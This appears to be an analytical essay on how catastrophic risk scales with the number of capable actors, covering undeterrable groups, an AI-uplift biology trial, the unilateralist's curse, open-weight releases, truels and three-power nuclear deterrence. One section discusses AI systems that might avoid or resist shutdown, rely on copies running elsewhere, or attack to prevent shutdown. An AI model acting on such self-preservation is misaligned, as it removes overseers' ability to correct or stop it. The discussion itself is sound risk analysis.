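They consider it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people want to exterminate humanity. Bostrom finds a rate of more than one in a million plausible, which would mean over 8,000 people, though he also counts anyone willing to destroy civilization. Bleek knows of only two non-state attempts to make biological agents and spread them through the air, Aum's and the anthrax letters of 2001, but that count can't settle how many people have such aims because it leaves out those who would have tried if it had been easy.

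### Do extreme motives and competence coincide?

Multiplying N by a fixed u assumes that capable groups are as likely as any others to be undeterrable. Kallenborn and Ackerman give reasons to doubt this. The ambitions of would-be destroyers have far outrun their abilities, and a lone individual would find the task much harder than a group would. A group generally needs members who share the motive, and few ideologies can supply it. They judge the likelihood of terrorists causing existential harm in the near to medium term to be extremely low. (Their standard is extinction or global collapse, so the chance of reaching Bostrom's lower threshold should be somewhat higher.)

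If capable groups were only a tenth as likely as others to be impossible to deter, the chance that 1,000 capable groups would include at least one such group would fall from 9.5 per cent to 1 per cent. With 100,000 capable groups, it would still be 63 per cent.

Aum supports part of the objection, because the traits that made its members willing, such as obedience to a guru and contempt for outsiders, also made them bad at the work. But members didn't need an apocalyptic motive to join, since the movement began peacefully and its leadership introduced the violent aims later. Many of those who staffed the weapons plants probably didn't know what they were making. One man with the motive and a dozen obedient helpers were enough to start a programme, so the ideological barrier is lower than it looks.

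The objection also weakens as capability spreads. Suppose that 100 out of a million groups cannot be deterred. While the technology requires rare skill, the few groups able to use it may include none of those 100. If it becomes so easy that all million groups can use it, all 100 can too, however incompetent they are at everything else.

AI could have this effect by giving such groups the competence they lack. A secretive group could use it to get the second opinion that Aum couldn't safely seek, and if the system did technical work on request, the group wouldn't have to convert experts to its cause. One sizeable randomized trial has tested the narrower question of whether AI can teach laboratory skills.

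Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks that model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests. Four of those 77 (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the other 76 (6.6 per cent), a difference that was not statistically significant.

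People with AI got further on average. Of those with AI, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of those without it, though this difference could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they devised after seeing the results. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. If that meant 1.4 times as many capable groups, 1,000 groups would become 1,400, and the chance that at least one is undeterrable would rise from 9.5 to 13 per cent.

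The trial could easily have missed a larger effect. So few people finished that it had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. But the work was also easier than a real project, because the organizers supplied the materials and a working laboratory and split the job into separate, simplified tasks. The participants were novices, and Hong and colleagues point out that novices, unlike experts, may not recognize a wrong answer or know what to ask next. The group to worry about may be more like Aum, with scientists trained in a neighbouring field.

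The trial's main limitation is that its models date from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, and note that specialized biology systems that make fewer errors have appeared since. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. The trial is decent evidence that the AI of summer 2025 did not turn novices into virologists, but it is weak evidence about later systems.

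### What an AI system could lose

A threat can deter an AI system only if the system foresees it, cares about something the threat would take away, and would act differently as a result. Even a system that doesn't fear death could have reason to avoid a shutdown, which would stop it from pursuing almost any long-term goal. Its operators could also threaten to retrain it or cut off its computing power and money. Kallenborn and Ackerman mention a superintelligence that ruins the world in order to calculate the last digit of pi. Destruction is not its goal, so in principle a credible threat to stop the calculation could deter it.

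In practice, each part of the condition could fail. A system confident of winning expects no punishment. A system that cares about its goal and has copies running elsewhere loses little when one copy is shut down. And a system that expects its developer to retrain or replace it within months is like Goemans's desperate leaders, because good behaviour won't save it. A developer might strengthen the threat by giving the system something to lose, such as a promise to keep it running if it behaves well, provided it believes the promise. The threat of shutdown won't deter a system that doesn't care whether it continues, but such a system also has one less reason to attack, since it gains nothing by preventing a shutdown.

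While an AI system obeys a human operator, others can threaten the operator instead of the system. If the system acts on its own, its copies are not independent, so a training flaw that made one impossible to deter would probably do the same to the rest.

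## The unilateralist's curse

Undeterrable actors are dangerous because of what they want, but an actor that wants the best for everyone can do as much damage by misjudging an act. The more actors can perform that act, the more likely one of them is to misjudge it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

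In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, any of twenty countries could cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one judges that the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead, lowering the temperature for everybody. In a real case, probably only four governments knew how the hydrogen bomb worked until the late 1970s, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that secrecy shielded nuclear policy from public scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether that was a mistake. They are more confident that the landowner Thomas Austin made a mistake in 1859, when he brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia for hunting. Many others could have done the same before him.

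### The chance that somebody gets it wrong

Suppose N agents can each perform the same act alone. The act's value to the common good is V, whoever performs it. Nobody knows V, so each agent estimates it and acts if the estimate is positive. Each estimate equals V plus a random error. The errors are independent, and F(x) is the probability that an error is below x.

If V is negative, an agent correctly refrains when its error is less than −V, too small to make the act look good. This has probability F(−V). All N agents refrain with probability F(−V)^N, so the probability that at least one of them acts by mistake is

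1 − F(−V)^N.

This formula has the same form as the risk from N independent attackers, 1 − (1 − p)^N, with p equal to 1 − F(−V). Here p is the chance that one actor makes an honest mistake in a single decision, rather than the annual chance that it attacks.

Suppose errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and V is −1, so the harm is as large as a typical error. F(1) is 0.841, so a single agent acts by mistake 16 per cent of the time. The risk that at least one agent does so is 29 per cent with two agents and 49.9 per cent with four, although Bostrom and colleagues describe it as passing 50 per cent there. It is 58 per cent with five agents and 97 per cent with twenty.

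None of these agents is biased, since each is as likely to underestimate V as to overestimate it. But the most optimistic agent determines whether the act happens, and the highest of five estimates is on average 1.16 above the true value. Economists call the same problem in auctions the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. A beneficial act fails to happen only if every agent underestimates it. At V = +1, all five would refrain about once in 10,000 times.

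Mistakes are much rarer when an act is plainly terrible. At V = −3, the risk is 0.7 per cent with five agents and 13 per cent with a hundred. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) prove that the risk approaches 100 per cent as N grows, unless errors can never be large enough to make the act look good.

Catastrophic acts can still be subject to this kind of error. V is measured in units of the typical error, which can be huge for catastrophes, so an act could be ruinous and still have a V of only −1. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* that rare disasters leave little data, so people have to rely on models, and different models lead to very different views of what to do.

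Correlated errors lower the risk. If the five agents' errors had a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they had all consulted similar AI models, the risk at V = −1 would be about 41 per cent instead of 58 per cent.

### What it means to be the only one acting

A careful agent can correct for the curse without talking to anyone. Its choice makes a difference only if every other agent refrains, so it should estimate V on the assumption that all the others have considered the act and decided against it. Sensible bidders do something similar when they bid less than they think an item is worth.

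Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much caution this requires if V itself comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54, and with four agents the threshold is 1. In the two-agent case, an estimate of 0.54 implies an expected value of only 0.27, because good and bad acts were equally likely beforehand and the estimate is noisy. Learning that the other agent's estimate was below 0.54 lowers the expected value to 0, which leaves the agent indifferent between acting and not acting.

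With four agents and V = −1, the higher threshold cuts the risk of a mistaken act from 49.9 to 9 per cent. But a beneficial act with V = +1 then fails to happen 6 per cent of the time, up from well under 1 per cent.

Voting theorists had already used the idea of conditioning on being decisive. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, applied it to juries that must be unanimous, where a vote to convict matters only if all the other jurors also vote to convict. Their analysis also applies to the unilateralist's curse and shows that, in its simple form, the curse depends on agents not thinking about each other.

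Suppose an act is equally likely to be good or bad, and each of 15 agents receives a private signal that is right 75 per cent of the time. They all want the act to go ahead if it is more likely good than bad. If everyone with a favourable signal acted, one agent's decision to act would matter only if the other 14 had all received unfavourable signals. The probability that the act is good would then be 1/(1 + 3^13), about one in 1.6 million, so the agent should not act. But if everyone reasoned this way and nobody ever acted, the others' restraint would reveal nothing about their signals. For an agent with a favourable signal, the probability that the act is good would then be 75 per cent, so the agent should act.

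Neither rule is stable, and the solution is to act at random. Let x be the probability that an agent with a favourable signal acts. A decisive agent is indifferent when

0.75(1 − 0.75x)^14 = 0.25(1 − 0.25x)^14.

The left side measures the evidence that the act is good by multiplying the chance of a favourable signal by the chance that 14 others refrained. The right side does the same for a bad act. Solving gives x ≈ 0.15, so even an agent with a favourable signal holds back 85 per cent of the time.

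If the act is bad, at least one of the 15 agents now performs it 43 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent if they had all followed their signals. As the number of agents grows, the first figure tends to about 42 per cent rather than 100, because x shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, which keeps the total risk roughly constant.

Still, 42 per cent is a poor result for rational agents with a common goal, and large groups of them also fail to carry out a good act about 19 per cent of the time. If the 15 agents instead took a majority vote, each voting according to their own signal, they would choose wrongly only 1.7 per cent of the time, and larger groups would err even less often.

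Agents who share a goal do not need policing to follow the careful rule. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proves that the best strategy that identical agents can all adopt is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no single agent can improve the outcome by departing from it. But the agents need to know roughly how many others there are and to expect them to be careful too. One cautious agent among five achieves little if the other four act on their raw estimates, because at V = −1 there is still a 49.9 per cent chance that at least one of those four will act.

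### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can carry out such calculations in practice. They propose a principle of conformity, under which agents acting for the common good in this situation should become less willing to act alone, enough that the group's bias would be expected to disappear if everyone did the same. Agents can do this by sharing their information, by correcting their own estimates as above, or by letting the group decide while keeping their own opinions.

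The table compares several rules for five agents with independent, normally distributed errors.

| Rule | Harmful act (V = −1) happens | Beneficial act (V = +1) fails |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with a positive estimate acts | 58% | 0.01% |
| Anyone with an estimate above 1.13 acts | 8% | 5% |
| One agent, chosen arbitrarily, decides | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| All act on the average estimate | 1.3% | 1.3% |
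| Everyone must agree | 0.01% | 58% |

The threshold of 1.13 is roughly the best for five agents who cannot communicate. Sharing all their information gives the best result at these values, but it is sometimes impossible, and it is self-defeating if the dangerous act is itself sharing information. An agent who cannot hold a vote can still imagine one and act only if most of the others would probably approve.

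There are precedents for letting the group decide. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists stopped research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where the attendees agreed on guidelines.

Correlated errors make unilateral action safer but voting less reliable. At a correlation of 0.5, the majority's error rate in the table rises from 3 to about 11 per cent. The result of a vote also depends on who votes. Bostrom and colleagues note that some agents may be unable to act only because they thought the act was a bad idea and never developed the means. This would be a serious problem for AI, because people who think that building very powerful systems is too dangerous tend not to found companies to build them. A vote among the companies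 could therefore confirm a shared optimism.

A different objection is that many admirable acts were unilateral. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents on the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues also consider Galileo, and call it embarrassing that their principle seems to imply he should have obeyed the Church. They reply that people may remember lone dissenters' successes better than their failures, and that the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting excessive deference to authority.

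*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* responds that this deference persists. People still conform by reflex, stay loyal to their group and punish dissenters, so unilateral action may still be too rare. That seems right for most new ideas, because other people can examine and reject them later. Armstrong gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. The researcher should pass it on, because many later stages of testing are designed to catch them. He thinks the curse matters most where society lacks such safeguards, as with tail risks, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI belongs to all three categories.

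### How people behave

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people correct for the curse. The researchers ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with another 847. The eight experiments included scenarios for elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, and lawyers and judges, and economic games for members of the public. In each, everyone who could impose an event on the group had the same goal but different information about whether the event would further it.

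People often imposed an event that looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad surprise, and sometimes declined to impose an event that looked desirable. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people imposed events too often. But when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high, the fear of sole responsibility reduced this excess.

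In *Unilateralist*, Baldava simulated the game from the fifth experiment. A prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B, and the group opens box A unless at least one member insists on box B. Each member privately receives a signal that points to one box, with a stated probability of being right between 51 and 100 per cent. Members must decide how reliable a signal for B has to be before they insist on it.

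In a group of three, rational members would insist on B only with a signal at least 74 per cent reliable. This threshold rises to 92 per cent with 15 members and 97 per cent with 50. Baldava roughly fits the experimental data by assuming that people demand about 76 per cent in a group of three and only about 77 per cent in a group of 50. On that approximation, people are about cautious enough in small groups but hardly adjust as the group grows. If everyone used a threshold of 76 per cent, the chance of someone imposing box B when the prize was in A would rise from 16 per cent with three members to 59 per cent with 15.

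If the members were rational, the risk would instead fall from 19 per cent with three members to 10 per cent with 15, because a larger group is better able to wait for somebody to receive a nearly conclusive signal. So whether extra actors add risk depends partly on the evidence available to them. In the earlier example, where no signal was more than 75 per cent reliable, the risk stayed flat.

Increasing the prize from one cent to one dollar raises the simulated threshold by 4.4 points, to about 80 per cent in a group of three. This is more caution than the game calls for, which fits what Lewis and colleagues found about responsibility. If the pattern holds for AI developers, fear of blame may restrain a handful of companies that know what is at stake, though less so as their number grows. But the evidence comes from scenarios and small sums, and a company that has spent billions on a model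 faces other pressures.

### Publishing, releasing and deploying

The curse concerns honest mistakes about the common good. It does not explain Aum Shinrikyo, whose leader ordered attacks intended to kill people. It also does not fit a strong negative utilitarian, who disagrees with others about what is good and would have little reason to defer to them. Developers who cut safety work to beat a rival are also a separate problem, because their private gain differs from the common good.

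The unilateralist's curse fits decisions to publish dangerous research or release a dangerous model much better. Lewis and colleagues mention the team that synthesized horsepox, a relative of smallpox, and published its genome, although other researchers might have refrained for fear of helping someone make a weapon. An open-weight release is similar because nobody can undo it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that developers should weigh costs and benefits before each release, and that releasing the weights of a model able to create weapons of mass destruction would be irresponsible.

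Well-meaning developers could easily disagree about whether a given release does more good than harm. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the choice and finds that withholding a model delays only those who have no other route to a comparable ability. Restricting access therefore favors whichever side, attackers or defenders, can find substitutes faster, though other harms of release can still change which choice is better overall. The paper compares four policies, from controlled access to minimally restricted open weights, and each is best under some assumptions. Since the speeds are hard to measure, at least one developer in a large field may well overestimate the benefits of release, even if all of them are careful.

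The number of capable actors can also grow quickly. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management (2026)* cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. In OpenAI's August 2025 testing, its open model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. Open models from two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, did about as well.

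A developer that expects somebody else to release a similar model soon has reason to think its own decision matters less, since waiting may delay the release by only a few months. But that expectation is not evidence that release is good. The developer's choice matters most when its rivals have all looked at similar models and held back, and their restraint is a reason to doubt that release is good.

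A developer can reverse a refusal to release but not a release, so it can face the same decision many times. If its errors were independent each time, five reviews by one developer would carry the same 58 per cent risk at V = −1 as one review by each of five developers. In reality, a developer's errors probably persist from one review to the next, which makes the added risk smaller. There can also be more agents than companies, because each employee who can copy and leak a model's weights counts as an agent.

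A mistaken release can increase the other risks that depend on the number of capable actors, since one well-meaning decision could give many more people the means to engineer a deadly pathogen.

### When one refusal is enough

The same problem arises in reverse when a beneficial act needs everyone's consent. The most pessimistic agent then decides, and a good act fails with probability 1 − F(V)^N. At V = +1, each agent alone would approve the act 84 per cent of the time, but a group of five would block it 58 per cent of the time and a group of ten 82 per cent.

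Bostrom and colleagues give the United Nations Security Council as an example, since any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. National interest explains some vetoes, but governments also appeal to the common good. In 2011, the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements, arguing that it would impede peace talks. The remedy is also reversed: someone who holds a veto should be more willing to agree than their own estimate suggests, because the veto matters only if everyone else is in favour.

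An agreement among AI developers to withhold a dangerous kind of model could fail in this way, because one sincere sceptic might refuse to sign. The usual solution is to let an agreement take effect once most parties have joined. That works for a research fund or a shared safety standard, which can do some good without every developer. It is much less effective for a promise not to publish something, because a single developer outside the agreement can still publish it.

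## The three-person duel and deterrence among three nuclear powers

The agents in the unilateralist's curse share a goal and differ only in what they know. Rivals who hope to outlast one another have a different problem, because each must guess whom the others will attack. Game theorists study this problem with the truel, a duel among three players. Adding a third player can make the most accurate shooter the most likely to lose, and under some rules it keeps all three from shooting.

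### From the duel to the truel

In a duel, two players with accuracies x and y take turns to shoot until one hits the other. The player who starts wins at once with probability x, and gets another turn only if both players miss. Its chance of winning, f, therefore satisfies

f = x + (1 − x)(1 − y)f, which gives f = x/(x + y − xy).

If a coin toss before each shot decides who fires, the chance of winning is x/(x + y). Under both rules, a player improves that chance by shooting more accurately.

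Ferguson's *Choice of Weapons for the Truel* traces the three-person duel to a 1946 puzzle in which the contestants shot at each other's balloons. In a variant that Martin Shubik proposed in 1954, each shooter is chosen at random from the survivors, and everyone wants to be the last one left. Suppose A, B and C hit their targets with probabilities 4/5, 3/5 and 2/5. A aims at B, and B and C both aim at A, because each would rather face the weaker of their two opponents in the final duel.

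The first hit comes from A with probability (4/5)/(4/5 + 3/5 + 2/5) = 4/9, and it eliminates B. With probability 5/9 it comes from B or C and eliminates A. The two survivors then fight a duel:

- If B is out, A beats C with probability 2/3, so A's overall chance is 4/9 × 2/3 = 8/27.
- If A is out, B beats C with probability 3/5, so B's overall chance is 5/9 × 3/5 = 9/27.
- C wins the remaining 10/27.

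In a duel with B under the same rule, A would win 57 per cent of the time. Adding C cuts that to 30 per cent, and the three players' chances of winning are then in reverse order of skill. A would do better with a lower accuracy of 0.59, just below B's, winning 37 per cent of the time because C would then aim at B.

Ferguson also worked out what happens if the players choose their accuracies one after another, each knowing the earlier choices. The first player chooses 1/2, the second chooses 1, and the third chooses just below 1/2. Their chances of winning are about 1/4, 1/3 and 5/12 respectively, so the least accurate player again has the best chance.

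### Turn order, simultaneous fire and the last round

The weakest player's advantage survives many changes to the rules, though its size varies a great deal. The table keeps the same three accuracies.

| Rule | A (0.8) | B (0.6) | C (0.4) | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 29.6% | 33.3% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Fixed order, passing allowed | 33.2% | 18.5% | 48.3% | 0% |
| Everyone fires at once, at the strongest rival | 11% | 8% | 69% | 12% |

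The second row comes from Ferguson and averages over whether A or B shoots first. In a fixed order, C's best strategy is to fire into the ground until A or B is out. If C hit A, B would shoot next, and C would win only 21 per cent of the time. By waiting, C gets the first shot at the survivor and has a 45 per cent chance of winning against A or 53 per cent against B. Under random order, passing doesn't guarantee C the first shot in the final duel. C would win 36.2 per cent of the time by always passing while three remain, slightly less than by shooting at A.

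When everyone fires at once, A and B often eliminate each other in the first round, and nobody aims at C. (B would gain slightly by firing at C instead, so the last row is not quite an equilibrium.) In *The simultaneous truel*, Kilgour (1971) found that in many such games the only equilibrium gives the poorest marksman the best chance of survival.

Players may also have goals other than being the last one standing. In *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels*, Bossert, Brams and Kilgour (2000) studied players who never miss and who want first to survive and then to have as few surviving opponents as possible. Each player also dislikes one opponent more than the other, which breaks any remaining ties between outcomes.

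If each player gets one turn, the first usually fires into the air and the second shoots the third, so two survive. The exception is when the other two both dislike the first player most. In that case, the first player shoots one of them, and the other shoots the first player. With more than one round of turns, exactly one player survives, and all the shooting happens in the first two rounds. If the players fire simultaneously, at most one survives a single round, and nobody survives a longer game. Everyone holding fire is not an equilibrium in any of these games.

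The result changes if the players can make an enforceable agreement. In the simultaneous games, an agreement to hold fire is then stable, meaning that no player or pair can guarantee itself a better outcome by breaking away. But three governments have no higher authority to enforce such an agreement.

Outcomes also depend on how far ahead the players look. In *When Lanchester met Richardson*, MacKay (2018) describes a truel between armies, each of which divides its fire between the other two and inflicts losses in proportion to its size. If every army wants to finish with the largest possible margin over the other two combined, either one army is strong enough to beat the other two or all three are annihilated. If each just wants to reduce its current rate of losses, two of them end up firing only at each other, and the weakest has the advantage because it can do the least damage. So the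 weakest player's familiar advantage depends partly on rivals attacking the biggest current threat without considering who will be left at the end.

### Any number of perfect shots

Now take n perfect shots with the same two priorities, survival first and fewer rivals second. They take turns in a fixed rotation, may pass, and never run out of bullets, and the game has no last round. Backward induction, which means solving the smallest game first and using its solution in the next, gives an alternating pattern:

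- **Two players shoot.** Whoever has the turn kills the other and is safe.
- **Three hold fire.** Anyone who shoots leaves one rival, who has the next turn and kills the shooter.
- **Four shoot.** A shot leaves three players, who will hold fire, so the shooter is safe and has one rival fewer. Someone who passes might be the next player's target.
- **Five hold fire.** A shot leaves four players, and the next of them will shoot somebody, quite possibly the player who has just fired.

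Six would shoot, seven would hold fire, and the pattern would keep alternating as the group grew. If real rivals behaved this way, asking whether risk rises with the number of actors would make little sense, because a third actor would bring peace and a fourth would end it. If one member of a group of five died of natural causes, the remaining four would start shooting.

The pattern is fragile, however, and more so with five players than with three. With three, anyone who shoots is certain to die, whatever the players believe about each other, but with five, holding fire is safe only if the others hold fire too. Suppose shooters pick their targets at random and a player expects the next one in the rotation to shoot. If that player shoots now, it has a one in three chance of being the next victim. If it passes, it has a one in two chance of dying, because it would have to survive the next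 player's shot and then another from one of the remaining four. Five players who expect each other to shoot would therefore have reason to do so, which would make their expectation correct.

The choice of targets also matters. In a group of four, the shooter doesn't care which of the other three it kills. If a member of a group of five knew that the next shooter would choose somebody else, it could fire safely, and the group would no longer hold fire.

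The computer scientist Donald Knuth argued instead, in a 1973 paper, that universal passing is optimal only with exactly three players. In *Archive discussion*, a newsgroup post, Chow (1996) called the argument unsatisfactory and reported that Knuth had agreed it was seriously flawed. Chow also objected to the common assumption that each player has a single optimal strategy, because with more than two players there may be several or none. In the five-player game, for example, either holding fire or shooting can be the best reply to what the others are doing.

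Three players who would otherwise hold fire will shoot if they know when the game will end. The player with the last turn can shoot without fear of a reply, and the others can foresee this and shoot earlier. That explains why Bossert and colleagues, whose games have a fixed number of rounds, always found shooting. Governments don't expect a last round on a known date, so the open-ended game is the better comparison in this respect. But a government that expects to lose its arsenal or fall from power soon is in much the same position as a player with the last turn.

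### What happens if the victim can shoot back

All these games leave out retaliation. A player who is hit can't harm anyone afterwards, so the truel describes a world in which no one has second-strike capability. Its players hold back only because they fear a third party.

If a victim could always fire back with perfect aim, shooting anyone would be suicidal. Players who put survival first would then hold fire in groups of every size, and it would no longer matter whether the number of players was odd or even.

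The intermediate case is more like the real one. Let r be the chance that a victim retaliates successfully, and p the chance that a given rival shoots you if you wait. In a duel, shooting first kills you with probability r and waiting kills you with probability p, so you are safer waiting as long as

p < r.

With several rivals, shooting one does not change the danger from the others, so the comparison between p and r stays the same. The number of rivals then matters only if it changes p or r. More rivals might raise p by creating more misunderstandings, and they lower r if several attackers together can destroy forces that would survive an attack by any one of them.

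Nuclear deterrence differs from a truel in other ways. A nuclear attack on one state would also harm bystanders, so even those not involved have a reason to prevent it. States can threaten, negotiate and form alliances, and they value much besides having fewer rivals. A decisive AI capability, however, would restore the truel's main assumption, because its holder could disarm a rival before the rival responded. Fear of that could lead developers to sabotage one another.

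These omissions create problems for Deaile's *The Problem with Three*, which applies the truel to the United States, Russia and China. Deaile directs the School of Advanced Nuclear Deterrence Studies at the US Air Force's Air University. In his version, China is the least accurate shooter, and its no-first-use policy resembles firing into the air, which leaves a duel between the United States and Russia. He recommends that the United States keep fast, accurate land-based missiles so that it can be the quickest and most accurate shooter.

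The model hardly supports that advice. In the truel, the most accurate player draws the others' fire and often has a worse chance of surviving than the least accurate. A missile force able to destroy Russian weapons before they launch would also lower r, making it more dangerous for Russia to wait in a crisis. Deaile does recognize that nuclear powers want everyone's weapons to stay unused, whereas truel players want to eliminate each other. Because of that difference, very little of the game's solution applies to nuclear deterrence.

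### Nobody can match everybody else

Deterrence between two nuclear powers can rest on parity, with each side matching the other's arsenal. Three powers cannot each match the other two combined. Call their arsenals A, B and C. If A is at least B + C and B is at least A + C, adding the two conditions gives

A + B ≥ A + B + 2C,

which is impossible unless C is zero. So at most one of the three can do it.

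The current numbers come close to that limit. NDTV's *India Adds More Nuclear Warheads* reports the stockpiles that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated for its 2026 yearbook. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) gives a slightly lower estimate for China, about 600 warheads. The deployed figures come from El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* and count warheads on missiles or at bomber bases.

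| State | Stockpile | Other two combined | Deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 4,320 | about 1,800 |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,020 | about 1,800 |
| China | 620 | 8,100 | about 34 |

Russia has 80 more warheads than the United States and China combined. SIPRI raised its estimate for Russia by more than that margin in the past year, adding 91 warheads, partly because it reassessed the evidence. If the United States wanted to match both rivals, it would need 5,020 warheads. Russia would then need 5,640 to match the United States and China, and the United States would need 6,260 in response. Each new total would exceed the previous one by 620, the size of China's arsenal.

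No treaty now prevents such a race. New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026, and China has never accepted a limit. The Pentagon expects China to exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030. El Cronista points out that China would have to build them several times faster than in 2025, when SIPRI estimates it added about 20. At 1,000, China would have about a quarter as many warheads as either the United States or Russia, but Russia's 4,400 would no longer match the American and Chinese totals combined.

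The same arithmetic complicates arms control, because a fair limit depends on which rivals each state counts. The leaders of the three countries met together for the first time on 19 November 2026, in Shenzhen, China. They promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but announced no agreement on arsenals, as Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. China has long held that the two larger powers should make substantial cuts first. According to El Cronista, Russia wants any new agreement to also cover Britain and France.

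### Richardson's arms race with more than two states

Matching is an extreme response, and a state might react to its rivals' weapons only in part. Lewis Fry Richardson's arms-race equations show when partial reactions are mild enough for an arms race to settle down. In a version where all N states behave alike, state i's armaments x_i change at the rate

dx_i/dt = k × (the total armaments of the other states) − a × x_i + g.

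Here k measures how strongly a state reacts to each unit of a rival's arms, a measures how strongly the cost of its own arms holds it back, and g is a constant pressure to arm from old grievances.

To find when the race settles, add up the equations for all N states. Each state's arms appear in the reactions of the N − 1 others, so the total X changes at the rate

dX/dt = (k(N − 1) − a)X + Ng.

Differences between the states always die away, at rate k + a, so only the total matters. The total settles at a finite level if k(N − 1) is below a, and otherwise grows without limit. For two states, the condition for settling is that k is below a.

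If k = 0.6 and a = 1, any two of these states are stable on their own, and each settles at armaments of g/(a − k) = 2.5g. With three states, k(N − 1) is 1.2, which exceeds a, so total armaments grow by about 20 per cent per unit of time once they are large. MacKay quotes Richardson's statement that a triplet of nations may be unstable even if each of its three pairs is stable.

The instability here comes from each state responding to the total armaments of all the others, including arms that its rivals acquired to use against each other. Three states can therefore be unstable together even if each pair would be safe on its own.

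The stability condition is equivalent to N < 1 + a/k, so the maximum number of states in a stable system depends on how strongly they react to one another. At k = 0.6, the limit is two states, while at k = 0.1 it is ten. If each state divided a fixed amount of attention among its rivals, k would fall as 1/(N − 1), and adding states would not affect stability.

The outcome also depends on which states arm against each other. Suppose two of the three ignore each other's arms and react only to the third, which reacts to both. The race then settles if k√2 < a, which holds here because 0.85 < 1. The third state's armaments level off at about 7.9g, roughly three times what it would need against one rival, and its two opponents' at about 5.7g each. This roughly describes the United States facing Russia and China, if those two don't arm against each other.

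But forming two blocs is no guarantee. If each bloc has two states and each state reacts fully to both opponents, the condition is 2k < a, which fails at k = 0.6. Allies would have to divide the response between them so that together they reacted like a single state.

Recent data don't look like a runaway arms race among the three powers. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that the world's military stockpiles held about 9,745 warheads in January 2026, around 130 (1.4 per cent) more than a year before. Part of that increase reflects the revised estimate for Russia, and the American stockpile didn't change. China's stockpile has grown much faster than the total, from the low 200s in 2020 to over 600, but in a runaway race all three stockpiles would rise together. The lapse of New START is too recent for these figures to show its effect.

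An arms race is also different from a war. Richardson's equations don't include a decision to attack, and large arsenals can be harder to destroy than small ones. The N-state condition shows how extra rivals could make a race endless, but a further argument is needed to show that such a race would lead to catastrophe.

### Is stable deterrence among three impossible?

Two recent papers make stronger claims than Richardson did. In *Deterrence Among Three to Twelve Nuclear Powers*, written for a Pentagon-sponsored project, Cioffi-Revilla (2024) argues that no levels of armaments can keep deterrence stable among three or more adversaries unless they form two alliances, which reduces the problem to two sides. He thinks military and diplomatic measures together could reduce the instability.

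The claim is right if stability requires every state to match the combined forces of all its rivals, but doubtful if it only requires that each state can retaliate. Suppose a state wants to be able to land 100 warheads on each rival after all of them have attacked it together. If half of its warheads always survive because they are on hidden submarines, it needs 200 against one rival, 400 against two and 600 against three. All the states can meet this requirement at once.

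Stable deterrence is much harder to achieve if the weapons are in silos. Suppose that all states have equal arsenals of single-warhead missiles, that each attacker aims one warhead at every silo, and that a warhead destroys its target 80 per cent of the time. The surviving share is then 20 per cent with one attacker, 4 per cent with two and 0.8 per cent with three. To have 100 surviving warheads for each attacker, a state would need 500 warheads against one attacker, 5,000 against two and 37,500 against three. Stable levels still exist in theory, but each new rival multiplies the number of warheads needed. The effect of extra nuclear powers therefore depends heavily on how their weapons are based.

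*Asymmetric Core*, a 2026 Air University abstract from AFSTRAT A5, adds regional nuclear states to three major powers. It argues that their presence "empties the Core" and makes simultaneous global stability mathematically impossible. In cooperative game theory, the core is the set of outcomes that no group of players can improve on by breaking away. For example, the core is empty when three people divide $100 by majority vote, because every division can be challenged. If two of them agree on $50 each, the third can offer one of them $60 and keep $40, and the person left out can then make a better offer.

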